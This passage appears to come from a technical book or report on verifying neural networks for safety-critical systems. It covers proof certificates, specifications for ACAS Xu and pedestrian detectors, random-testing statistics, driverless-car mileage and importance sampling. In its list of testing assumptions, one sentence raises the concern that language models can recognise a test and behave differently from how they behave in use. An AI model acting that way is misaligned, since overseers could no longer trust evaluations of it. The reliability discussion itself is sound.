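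### Certificates for network proofs

A mistake in a network prover can lead to a false proof. The seL4 and xv6 proofs avoid most of this risk because a small program checks every step. Some researchers want network provers to produce certificates, which are records of the proof that a simple, trusted program can check.

For the toy network with output y = h₁ + h₂, the certificate that y never exceeds 1 could consist of two inequalities:

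h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2.

The checker confirms that each inequality gives a valid upper limit on its ReLU. It then adds the inequalities to get y ≤ 1, which rules out any counterexample with y > 1. The check does not depend on how the prover found the inequalities. Farkas' lemma guarantees that whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives a contradiction such as 1 < 1. When the prover has split the problem into cases, the certificate needs one such sum for each case, and the checker also confirms that no case is missing.

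Omri Isac, Clark Barrett and colleagues added proof production to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and tested it on the ACAS Xu networks in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). Remi Desmartin and colleagues later wrote a proof checker in Imandra, a system in which they could also prove properties of the checker itself. The checker uses exact fractions, so rounding cannot affect its result.

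Certificates can become very long because they need an entry for every case, and Reluplex's proofs of a single ACAS Xu property involved more than a million cases. Most researchers expect that some true properties have no short certificate of any kind. Otherwise, every NP-complete problem would have short, checkable proofs for its "no" answers as well as its "yes" answers.

The approach also suits some provers better than others. Marabou solves linear inequalities, which lead naturally to weighted sums, while the fastest provers rely on millions of approximate bounds.

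Even a perfect certificate confirms only the statement being proved. If that statement is about exact real numbers, the certificate rules out mistakes by the prover but not rounding errors in the deployed network. Jia and Rinard's images exploited both kinds of error.

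## Where does a network's specification come from?

The most serious objection to the argument from simplicity is that a certificate is only as useful as the statement it confirms, and for most networks nobody can write a complete statement of correct behaviour. As Paven pointed out, engineers usually have examples of right answers but no rule that produces them.

How completely engineers can specify a network depends on its task. A network that replaces a table has a complete specification, because the table contains the right answers. For a network that steers an aircraft, engineers can write some rules but cannot specify the best action in every situation. For a network that recognises pedestrians, they cannot even define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

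### Networks that replace a table

The table behind the ACAS Xu networks could serve as their full specification. A small network will not reproduce every entry, but engineers can store the ones it gets wrong:

1. Train the network on the whole table. There is no need to hold back data for testing, because the table contains every case the network has to get right.
2. Compare the network with the table everywhere and list the disagreements.
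3. Copy the table's answers for those cases into a small table of exceptions.
4. In flight, look in the table of exceptions first, and run the network only if the current situation is not there.

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, built such a hybrid for two aircraft at the same altitude and at fixed speeds. That left the distance and two angles as inputs, and the table's values divided their range into 304,000 boxes. A fast, incomplete prover checked the network's advice in each box, and slower, complete provers checked the boxes it could not settle. Any box that failed went into the table of exceptions. The two best network designs agreed with the full table 95.4 and 95.8 per cent of the time.

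The German Aerospace Center calls these hybrids Safety Nets. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built them for two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. They ran the networks at all of the roughly 39 million grid points in the two tables. The networks' advice was correct at 99.65 per cent of the points in the horizontal system and 97.77 per cent in the vertical one.

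With its exceptions, each hybrid matches its table at every grid point, and Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets several of the European regulator's objectives for machine learning. A worse network would give the same result with more exceptions. The network does not need to be simple either, because the check runs it on every possible input, which would work equally well for any deterministic program with so few inputs.

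### Whole boxes and grid points

Checking grid points proves less than checking boxes. Suppose a table has entries at distances of 10,000 and 11,000 feet, and both call for a left turn. Even if the network advises a left turn at those two grid points, it might advise a right turn at 10,400 feet. If checking the box succeeds, it proves that the network advises a left turn at every distance in between.

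If the advice differs between the corners of a box, Damour and colleagues accept any advice that appears at a corner, so even the box proof does not determine exactly where the advice should change. In 87 per cent of their boxes, however, the table allows only one answer.

Christensen and colleagues instead round every input to the nearest grid point, so the network receives only inputs they have checked. But this changes what the system does between grid points, where the original table interpolates its scores. Suppose the score for "left" falls from 10 to 0 between two neighbouring points while the score for "right" rises from 0 to 2, and the system advises the turn with the highest score. Six-tenths of the way to the second point, the interpolated scores are 4 for "left" and 1.2 for "right", so the original table advises a left turn. The hybrid rounds to the second point and advises a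 right turn, even though it agrees with the table at both points.

### Why use a network at all?

If engineers already have a table of right answers, the main reason to use a network is memory. Christensen and colleagues put the memory needed for the ACAS X table at 4 gibibytes or more, while one current flight management computer has 512 megabytes. Both of their hybrids would fit:

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
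|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Table of exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Whole hybrid | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain list of advice, one byte per grid point | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

The comparison with 4 gibibytes makes the saving look more impressive than it is, because these problems are much smaller than ACAS X. The horizontal system, for example, fixes the speed of both aircraft. The hybrids also return only the advice at the nearest grid point, and a plain list could store that advice in less memory than either hybrid. Christensen and colleagues estimate that better storage would shrink the vertical hybrid to about 20 MiB, but packing two pieces of advice into each byte would shrink the list to about 17 MiB.

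Compression could matter more at full scale. Christensen and colleagues estimate that ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion grid points for each network. They have not built a hybrid of that size, and the number of exceptions it would need is unknown.

Besides any memory it saves, a network sometimes outperforms the ACAS Xu table because its output varies continuously, as Katz and colleagues note. A hybrid that treats every departure from the table as an error loses much of that advantage.

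### Rules for a controller

In control problems, engineers know what outcome they want, but they cannot work out the right output for each input from that alone. For example, a collision-avoidance system should prevent collisions, but whether a left turn now will prevent one depends on how both aircraft move afterwards and what the system advises next.

Engineers therefore write rules for situations where the answer seems clear. The third of the ten ACAS Xu rules covers an intruder that is almost directly ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and flying towards the aircraft, with both aircraft moving fast. In that situation, the network must not advise "clear of conflict".

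These conditions cover about one part in 40 million of the network's input range, although head-on encounters are far more important than their small share of that range. The rule is also easy to satisfy because it permits a weak or strong turn to either side, even if the intruder is slightly to that side.

Adding rules helps only up to a point. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) shows that the inputs that should produce "weak left" form an irregular region, which it describes as impractical to define by hand. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) proposes generating rules automatically and measures their coverage as the share of relevant inputs that satisfy at least one rule's precondition. Rules with high coverage apply to most relevant inputs, but they may still specify the wrong output.

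Another gap is that each ACAS Xu rule concerns a single piece of advice. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whether following the advice second by second keeps the aircraft apart. They assumed perfect sensors, a pilot who obeys instantly and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They worked backwards from every possible near-collision, defined as less than 500 feet of horizontal distance and no vertical separation, to see whether the system could have led there.

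Their search usually found a failure in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. In another, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but the turn was too late.

Such failures were rare among random encounters. Bak and Tran found about 17 near-collisions in each batch of 1.5 million simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude. When they limited the speed of the aircraft using the system to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they could prove that a version of the system with rounded inputs was safe.

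"No collisions" is therefore a usable specification for the whole system, but not for the network alone. Proving it requires a model of the aircraft, the pilot and the intruder, just as the fuel gauge's proof required a model of the tank. Bak and Tran's proof, for example, assumes that the intruder does not turn.

### Pedestrians and pixels

*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) uses an automated braking system as its example. A network checks camera images for pedestrians, and a conventional program brakes if the network reports one within a set distance. The program's requirement is easy to write, but the network's would have to begin "if the image shows a pedestrian", and nobody knows how to write that condition as a formula over pixels.

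The formula would have to work for pedestrians of every size, in any clothing, light or weather. Such a formula would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, so engineers would not need to train one.

The set of images the camera will encounter has no precise definition either. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that verifiers usually approximate it with small regions around the training examples and check local robustness within each one.

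These regions leave out most real images. Two people's handwritten 7s, for example, usually differ by far more than 0.1 in some pixel, because one has ink where the other has blank paper. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) found that the regions verifiers can handle are too small to cover the images in a test set.

That paper proposes defining regions by the network's internal state instead. The method records which units tend to be on or off for images of a 7, then uses a prover to try to prove that every input with that pattern is classified as a 7. Such patterns covered 84 per cent of the images in a standard set of handwritten digits. But the patterns come from the network under test. If the network has learned to treat some 1s as 7s, those 1s may share the pattern, and the proof would certify the wrong answer.

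### Robust and wrong

Specifying local robustness assumes that a small change to an image never changes what it shows. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that this assumption can fail. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5. A network that labels the original correctly and is robust to changes of that size must also label the 5 as a 3, which is wrong.

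They then attacked a digit classifier that came with a proof. For 87 per cent of test images, the proof guaranteed the right answer even if every pixel's brightness changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is enough to fade part of one stroke and add a faint new one. Tramèr and colleagues altered digits within this limit so that people would read them differently, and compared the network's answers with those of human volunteers:

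- On images altered by an automatic method, the network agreed with people 60 per cent of the time.
- On images altered by hand, it agreed 12 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance.

The proof was correct, but it proved the wrong property. A smaller limit would make the property more reasonable, but the proof would cover fewer images, and the network might still misclassify images with larger changes that people barely notice. A better measure of distance is also hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building a measure that always places images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

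Their experiments used handwritten digits because no one had trained networks to withstand such large changes to other kinds of images. For photographs, provers can usually handle only changes too small to turn one object into another, so the more pressing problem is how little the proofs cover.

### A more expressive language

Some properties used to be difficult to state only because VNN-LIB, the standard language engineers use to write properties for network provers, was too limited. Its first version could describe only one network with one input list and one output list, and it had no precise rules about what a property written in it meant.

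Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out a new version that can express several further kinds of property:

- **Repeated use of one network.** A fuel gauge's reading should not fall when the fuel level rises and everything else stays the same. Stating this requires two copies of the network with different inputs.
- **Several networks.** Engineers can ask whether a network still gives nearly the same answers after retraining or after conversion to low-precision numbers.
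- **Hidden layers.** A property can refer to values inside the network as well as to its inputs and outputs.
- **Several inputs and outputs.** A network might take an image together with data about the camera, and return both a label and a position.
- **Number types.** A question can specify 32-bit arithmetic. If it specifies real numbers instead, the engineer explicitly accepts that the prover may ignore rounding.

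The old format allowed only one network, so engineers merged several into a single file, and the file they verified was not the one they deployed. In the new format, Roy and colleagues also gave every question an exact mathematical meaning, and they checked the definitions for consistency in Agda, a proof assistant. All the main-track benchmarks at VNN-COMP 2026 used the new format, although Ladner and colleagues report that some tools fell back on the old one when they encountered unsupported features.

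The new version makes it easier to state properties that engineers already understand. It still describes relations between numbers, so it does not define what a pedestrian is.

### Networks written from a specification

Verification becomes much easier when the specification comes before the network. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) studies small networks that were made without training. A language model wrote them from plain English descriptions, using a short program to set every weight. One network checks card numbers, another finds the day of the week for a date, and another finds the shortest path between two points.

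Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that 12 of 15 such networks give exactly the right answer on every input in a stated range, after correcting one number in one of them. They then wrote 30 new specifications and gave each to a fresh session of Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 30 resulting networks, 25 were provably exact at the first attempt. The other five calculated income tax and were within 11 cents of the right amount at every whole dollar up to $2 million.

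These proofs also cover rounding. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, exactly. If all the weights and inputs are whole numbers, and the absolute values of the terms in each sum add up to no more than 2²⁴, the computer never rounds, whatever order it adds them in. Running the network on every input is then a proof about the network as deployed. Similar reasoning works for short binary fractions such as ¼.

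The structure of the networks made the proofs quick. The card-number network accepts 10¹⁶ inputs, but its calculation depends only on running totals, so the proof had to cover just 145 cases and took a tenth of a second. A network of the same design did no better than chance after training on more than ten million examples.

When Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately changed single weights, random tests with 20,000 inputs missed 42 of the 567 changes that made a network wrong, while the exact checks used in the proofs caught all 567. The only number they had to correct was in the calendar network, and it had made every date wrong by one day.

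But such a check can find only departures from the specification. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a network built from an outdated tax schedule would also pass. The networks also fail without warning on inputs outside their stated range. The calendar network returns a weekday even for a date that does not exist, so other software has to check the date first.

These results support the idea that a network can be easy to verify, but they do not show that it is easier to verify than a program. Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede that the program itself is simpler for a rule that stands alone. They see a use for written networks where the hardware runs only networks, or where a larger model combines learned and exact parts.

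### Conventional software has wrong requirements too

A defender of the simplicity argument can reply that conventional software has the same weakness. Rushby's fuel-pumping program can meet its written requirements and still leave the aircraft unbalanced.

This reply is partly right, because a handwritten pedestrian detector would need the same missing definition as a trained one. The difficulty comes from the task, not from the use of a network, so it is unfair to compare a network that recognises pedestrians with a program that pumps fuel and conclude that networks are harder to specify.

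However, a wrong requirement is easier to deal with than a missing one. Engineers can read the rule for pumping fuel, notice that it ignores balance and add a condition, but they have no rule defining "pedestrian" that they could correct. A program's code also records some of its programmers' intentions, because they had to decide what to do in each case they thought of. A reviewer can look through the code for a case they forgot, but trained weights contain no comparable record to review.

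The reply also does not restore the claimed advantage. When a task has a full specification, a proof about a network may be easy, but engineers can usually write a program or use the table instead. The tasks where networks are most useful have no complete specification for either a network or a program to meet.

People who cannot define a pedestrian can still recognise one in an image, so their judgement can take the place of a specification for one input at a time. These judgements cannot support a proof about all inputs, but engineers can use them to count a network's errors on a sample of images and estimate how often it will fail in use.

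## What does random testing prove, and how many tests does it take?

If a network passes many randomly chosen tests, a simple formula gives an upper limit on how often it will fail in use. The number of tests needed depends on how rare failures must be, not on how many inputs the network has, so random testing works even for networks with too many inputs to test on a grid. But something has to judge whether each answer is correct, and tests that have to run in real time take too long to show that a failure rate is very low.

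### From passed tests to a limit on failures

Let p be the probability that the network fails on an input drawn from the operational profile, the distribution of inputs it receives in use. One random input passes with probability 1 − p, so M independent inputs all pass with probability (1 − p)ᴹ.

Suppose an engineer wants to show that p is below some small number e. If p were e or more, the chance of M passes in a row would be at most (1 − e)ᴹ. The engineer chooses a second small number, d, and runs enough tests to make

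(1 − e)ᴹ ≤ d, which takes about M = ln(1/d)/e tests,

where ln is the natural logarithm. If every test passes, the engineer can state with confidence 1 − d that p is below e. For example, 0.99 multiplied by itself 299 times is just under 0.05, so 299 passes in a row show with 95 per cent confidence that the network fails on less than 1 per cent of inputs.

In the 2004 patent application, Zakrzewski applied this formula to networks that replace a reference function. Each test draws a random input, runs both the network and the reference function, and checks that their outputs differ by no more than the set limits. A single failure is enough to reject the network. The engineer can then retrain it or accept wider limits.

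Zakrzewski compared this formula with a more general one, the Chernoff bound, which requires

M = ln(1/d)/(2e²).

The Chernoff bound holds for any test result, even when half the tests fail, which is when chance affects the observed rate most. Nobody would certify such a network, so the engineer needs a guarantee only for the case with no failures, which takes far fewer tests. The table shows the difference for d = 10⁻⁶ at a million tests a second.

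| Failure probability to rule out | Tests if none fail | Time | Tests by the Chernoff bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 million | 14 seconds | 6.9 × 10¹² | 80 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 138 million | 2.3 minutes | 6.9 × 10¹⁴ | 22 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1.38 billion | 23 minutes | 6.9 × 10¹⁶ | 2,200 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 13.8 billion | 3.8 hours | 6.9 × 10¹⁸ | 219,000 years |

Extra confidence requires relatively few additional tests. Lowering d from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ in the bottom row raises the number of tests from 13.8 billion to about 20.7 billion, which still take less than six hours to run.

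### Why the number of inputs does not matter

The formula has no term for the number of input variables, because each test only passes or fails. Zakrzewski points out that a problem with 200 variables needs the same number of tests as one with two, although each test takes somewhat longer. Running 20.7 billion random tests takes about 17 minutes, while testing a grid over 20 variables at the same speed would take more than 400 billion years.

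In exchange, random testing gives a weaker result than the grid method, which proves that no input in the box breaks the limits. Random testing shows only that inputs that break the limits are rare. It doesn't show where they are or how large the errors might be.

For example, the 63,000 random samples that Sidrane and colleagues drew at each fuel level largely missed the fuel gauge's worst errors. The same formula applies to the largest error in a sample, so with 95 per cent confidence, inputs with larger errors make up less than about 1 in 21,000 of the range they sampled. The random search was consistent with the proof because these inputs existed but were rare.

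### What the confidence level means

A 95 per cent confidence level describes how often the test procedure leads to a wrong conclusion, not the probability that a network that passes is good. Suppose a company trains many networks that each fail on exactly 1 per cent of inputs. About 5 per cent of them will pass 299 tests by luck, and the conclusion that p is below 1 per cent will be wrong for every network that passes. Calculating the probability that a particular network is good also requires a prior belief about how good such networks are.

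Bayesian statistics makes that belief explicit. The engineer states how likely each value of p seemed before the tests, and updates those probabilities using the results. If every value from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely, which is called a uniform prior, then after M tests without a failure the expected value of p is

1/(M + 2).

This is also the probability that the network fails on the next input. After 13.8 million passes, it is about 1 in 14 million.

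Zakrzewski considered the uniform prior very cautious, because it treats a 95 per cent failure rate as just as likely as a 5 per cent one. Priors that rule out values of p above some limit gave lower estimates. However, Zhao, Banks and colleagues warn in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that a uniform prior can be dangerously optimistic when failures are rare, because it adds unjustified assumptions. Suppose experience shows that networks of a certain kind always fail on at least 1 in 50,000 inputs. A network that fails at exactly that rate still has about a 14 per cent chance of passing 100,000 tests. If it passes, the uniform prior gives an estimate of 1 in 100,000, which is half the true rate.

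### What the tests assume

The calculation depends on four assumptions, and more tests cannot make up for a false one.

- **The engineer knows the operational profile.** The ACAS Xu rule about an intruder almost directly ahead covers about one part in 40 million of the input range. If an engineer draws 13.8 million inputs uniformly from that range, there is about a 70 per cent chance that none of them tests the rule. A network that always broke it would probably pass.
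- **The draws are independent.** Readings taken one second apart are nearly identical, so an hour of recorded flight contains 3,600 readings but far fewer independent tests.
- **An oracle can judge every answer.** An oracle is whatever determines whether an output is correct, such as a reference function or a person. If it misses half of all failures at random, the true limit on p is twice as high as the calculated one. If it makes the same mistakes as the network, the tests give no limit at all.
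- **Nothing changes after testing.** The weights, the other software and the conditions of use all have to stay the same. The system must also behave in tests as it does in use, which is a particular concern with language models that can recognise a test.

Zakrzewski conceded that having to assume a profile could count as a weakness, but argued that every statistical reliability calculation for aircraft needs a similar assumption.

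The need for an oracle is a greater obstacle for tasks such as recognising pedestrians. A person who checked one image a second without a break would need 160 days for 13.8 million images, and more than 650 years for 20.7 billion. People also make mistakes. If a checker wrongly marked one correct answer in a thousand as a failure, 13.8 million tests would produce about 13,800 false alarms, and someone would have to review each one.

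### From evaluations to flight hours

Aviation sets its targets per flight hour, while the formula gives a probability per evaluation. A network that runs once a second runs 3,600 times an hour. To meet a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, its failure probability per evaluation should be below

10⁻⁹/3,600, or about 2.8 × 10⁻¹³.

At ten evaluations a second, the figure falls to 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴. (Zakrzewski gives 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ for this rate, which appears to be a mistake.) Showing that the failure probability is below 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ with d = 10⁻⁹ takes about 7.5 × 10¹³ tests, or more than two years at a million tests a second.

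Dividing by 3,600 is always safe, because the chance of at least one failure in an hour cannot exceed the sum of the chances for each evaluation. But it may be much stricter than necessary. Aircraft systems often smooth their signals, so a single wrong output may have no effect. Suppose it takes three wrong outputs in a row to do any harm. If failures were independent and each evaluation failed with probability p, the chance of three in a row would be p³, and a p of 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ would be low enough.

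Failures are unlikely to be independent, though. If the aircraft is in a state that the network handles badly, it will probably still be in that state a second later, so one wrong output makes two more in a row much more likely. In the extreme case, the first failure always leads to two more, and smoothing brings almost no benefit. The requirement can therefore lie anywhere between 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ and 6.5 × 10⁻⁵, which differ by a factor of more than 200 million. Engineers need a model of how the inputs change over time to find out where in that range it lies.

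### Why testing in real time cannot reach the target

Showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour with d = 10⁻⁹ takes 20.7 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 2.4 million years, regardless of how many times an hour the system runs.

Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot establish the reliability that aircraft need. They considered a system allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. One copy that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

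They also examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed faults. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

The second shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two of the three fail together on about 3 inputs in 10¹². John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than there would be if failures were independent. Confirming that shared failures are rare enough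 would take as long as testing the whole system. Combining networks by majority vote has the same problem, because an input that is hard for one network is likely to be hard for the others.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. If observers with no prior knowledge see a system run for t hours without failing, they should give even odds that it will run for at least another t hours. They would therefore have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing before giving even odds that it will last another billion.

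Other evidence could justify a stronger starting belief, but Littlewood and Strigini found that evidence weak too. If a development method has produced ten systems and all were reliable enough, the chance that the next one falls short is still 1 in 12, assuming a uniform prior. They did not consider the 10⁻⁹ failure target unreasonable, because it still allows about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

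### Testing faster than real time

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that run rarely but can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second and the system runs only once a day, the expected testing time before a failure falls to 1.3 years. They doubted this would help much in practice, because flight controls run at least ten times a second, systems that run less often usually do more work each time, and checking each answer takes time.

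A small network can be such an exception. The fuel gauge takes six millionths of a second to produce a reading. If it runs once a second in flight, a computer can compute an hour's worth of readings in about 0.02 seconds. Testing 20.7 billion hours' worth would take 14 years on one processor, or about five days on a thousand. This assumes the tank model, which supplies the right answers, runs just as fast.

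Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledged that faster and cheaper computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, but they now saw more reason to doubt the oracle and the software that runs the tests. For example, if there is one chance in a thousand that the tank model has an undetected serious error, no number of passed tests can lower that probability.

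They also denied setting a fixed limit on what testing can show, though others often cited them as having done so. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. Ashmore (2014) similarly argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

### Combining a proof with tests

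Conservative Bayesian inference partly makes up for the shortage of tests. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed an early version in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). An engineer may have good reason to be 90 per cent confident that a system meets a certain target, but no basis for a full prior over p. The method requires only the partial belief, and uses the worst result from all the priors consistent with it.

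Suppose a proof makes an engineer 90 per cent confident that a system never fails. The other 10 per cent covers mistakes in the proof, and in that case p could have any value. After M tests without a failure, the method works out the worst case as follows:

1. If p is large, the system would almost certainly have failed a test by now, so the passes rule this out.
2. If p is tiny, the passes cannot rule it out, but it adds little to the expected failure probability.
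3. The worst value lies in between, at about p = 1/M. A system that fails this often has roughly a one in three chance of passing all M tests.
4. With that value, the expected failure probability comes to about 0.04/M.

The uniform prior gives an expected failure probability of about 1/M, so the engineer's confidence in the proof reduces the number of tests needed by a factor of about 25. Reaching an expected failure probability of 10⁻⁹ would take about 39 million tests instead of a billion. With 99 per cent confidence in the proof, it would take about 4 million.

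This kind of argument suits a network that replaces a table, because a proof can cover every input, but not a pedestrian detector, because nobody can be 90 per cent confident that one never makes a mistake. An engineer might be 90 per cent confident that the detector fails on at most one image in 10,000. Passed tests can then remove the remaining doubt about that claim, but the worst-case estimate of the failure rate never falls below 1 in 10,000, because the engineer's belief allows the rate to be exactly that.

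Zhao and colleagues proposed this approach for deep networks, using evidence from design, training and formal verification to support the initial belief. It is difficult to turn local robustness proofs into a number such as 90 per cent, because the proofs cover only small regions around chosen inputs. The method protects against a badly chosen prior, but the engineer still has to justify the partial belief. The published theorems also assume independent tests and a constant operational profile.

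### How far must a driverless car drive?

Driverless cars rely on large networks for a task that has no complete specification, but nobody needs one to recognise a crash. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the zero-failure formula to calculate how far such cars would have to drive to match human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. For 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives

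ln(20)/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) = 275 million miles without a death.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance for less serious outcomes and for stricter questions:

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without a failure to show that the rate is no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
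| Miles to measure a similar rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show that the rate is 20 per cent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distances rise sharply after the second row because the later questions require enough failures to estimate a rate. Estimating a rate to within 20 per cent, for instance, takes about 96 failures.

In September 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, published an analysis of more than 270 million miles driven without a human at the wheel. Its cars were in 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury, and 95 per cent fewer causing serious injury or death, than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas.

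The evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo's detailed figures imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 at the human rate. Chance alone cannot explain such a large gap. The human figure includes a correction for injury crashes not reported to the police, which Waymo puts at 32 per cent of the total. Without that correction, human drivers would still have nearly four times as many injury crashes per mile.

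The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Even with no deaths, 271.3 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock require. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, even if the Waymo car was not at fault, because Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault.

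The published reduction in serious crashes implies that Waymo's cars had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or a death. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, so the true death rate for Waymo's cars could be anywhere from well below the human average to close to it. A lower death rate is plausible because serious crashes as a whole are so much rarer, but it is inferred from those crashes rather than from a count of deaths.

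Kalra and Paddock used the national death rate for all roads as their benchmark, whereas the 2026 analysis covers only ordinary streets in five metropolitan areas, none of which gets much snow. Its results therefore do not establish how safe the cars are on freeways or in snow, where the operational profile is different.

### What software updates do to the evidence

The formula assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same. Lorenzo Strigini made this point when defending the RAND calculation in a 2025 email discussion, quoted in Jones (2025), *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. But Waymo combines the miles from every version of its software and hardware, because splitting them up would leave too few for each version.

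A combined record shows how safe the fleet has been on average, which is the right measure of its past effect on road safety. It is weaker evidence about the current version. Suppose a new version has driven five million miles without a death. From those miles alone, the formula gives an upper bound of about 60 deaths per 100 million miles, or 55 times the human rate. Using the earlier miles as well requires a separate argument that the update did not make the car more dangerous.

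That argument is hard to make because fixing one fault can introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the system for a long time afterwards. Waymo instead evaluates each new version against safety criteria before release, then uses road data to check whether that process works. A steady record over many updates is evidence that the process works, but it cannot rule out a rare and serious fault in the latest version.

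Retraining a network makes the problem worse because it can change every weight at once. If the network replaces a table, engineers can rerun all 13.8 million tests in seconds or minutes, but nobody can drive 271 million miles again after every update.

### Do networks gain anything?

The formula applies equally to a network, a handwritten program and a look-up table. Zakrzewski recommended the method for several other kinds of component.

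A feedforward network is easier to test in practice because each evaluation is fast and the output depends only on the current input, so one input is a complete test. On the fuel-gauge network, 13.8 million tests could run in under 90 seconds, while the same number would take more than 11 years on the statistical sampler that Sidrane and colleagues compared it with. A program that remembers earlier inputs may need an even longer test, because its output can depend on everything that has happened since takeoff.

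But this advantage comes from the network's structure rather than its training. A table or a short program without loops or stored data is just as easy to test. A network also loses much of the advantage once it controls something. Each piece of advice from ACAS Xu affects the network's next input, so testing whether the system prevents collisions requires simulating a whole encounter.

Random testing is most useful for networks that have a fast reference function but too many input variables for a grid or a complete prover. A network that replaces a slow 20-variable simulation could be an example, if engineers have time to run the simulation millions of times. Where people have to judge each answer, the network's speed hardly matters, because the judging takes nearly all the time.

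## Can other statistical methods reach rarer failures?

Some methods can estimate failure rates of 10⁻⁹ or lower from thousands or millions of runs of a network, where plain random testing needs billions. They save runs by concentrating on inputs that seem likely to cause failures, so the estimate is too low if they miss an important group of failures. Other well-known statistical guarantees for networks, such as randomised smoothing and conformal prediction, serve different purposes and reveal little about rare failures.

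### Importance sampling

In plain sampling, almost every run tests an input that passes. That is acceptable if the engineer needs only an upper limit on the failure probability and no test fails, but measuring a small probability requires many failures. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives 10ʳ⁺² as the number of runs needed to estimate a probability of about 10⁻ʳ with an error of 10 per cent. For 10⁻⁹ that is 10¹¹ runs, which would produce about 100 failures.

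Importance sampling makes failures common in the tests and then corrects for it. The engineer draws inputs from a different distribution and gives each failure the weight

w(x) = f(x)/q(x),

where f(x) is the probability density of x in use and q(x) is its density in the tests. The estimated failure probability is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs. A failing input that is a million times more common in the tests than in use therefore counts as a millionth of a failure.

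Suppose the error x in a sensor reading follows a standard normal distribution, and the network gives a wrong output whenever x is 6 or more. The probability of this is 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the engineer instead draws x from a normal distribution centred on 6, half of the runs fail. A failure at x = 6 has a weight of e⁻¹⁸, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, and larger errors have smaller weights. About 700 runs are enough to estimate the probability with an error of 10 per cent.

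Choosing q is hard because engineers rarely know in advance where a network fails. *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses adversarial attacks, which search for small changes to an input that fool a network, to find where to sample. This worked on handwritten digits and small photographs, but Tit and Furon acknowledge that it can't handle images as large as those in ImageNet, a standard photo collection. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) uses neural networks to shape q, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies importance sampling to rare outputs of language models.

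### Splitting a rare failure into common steps

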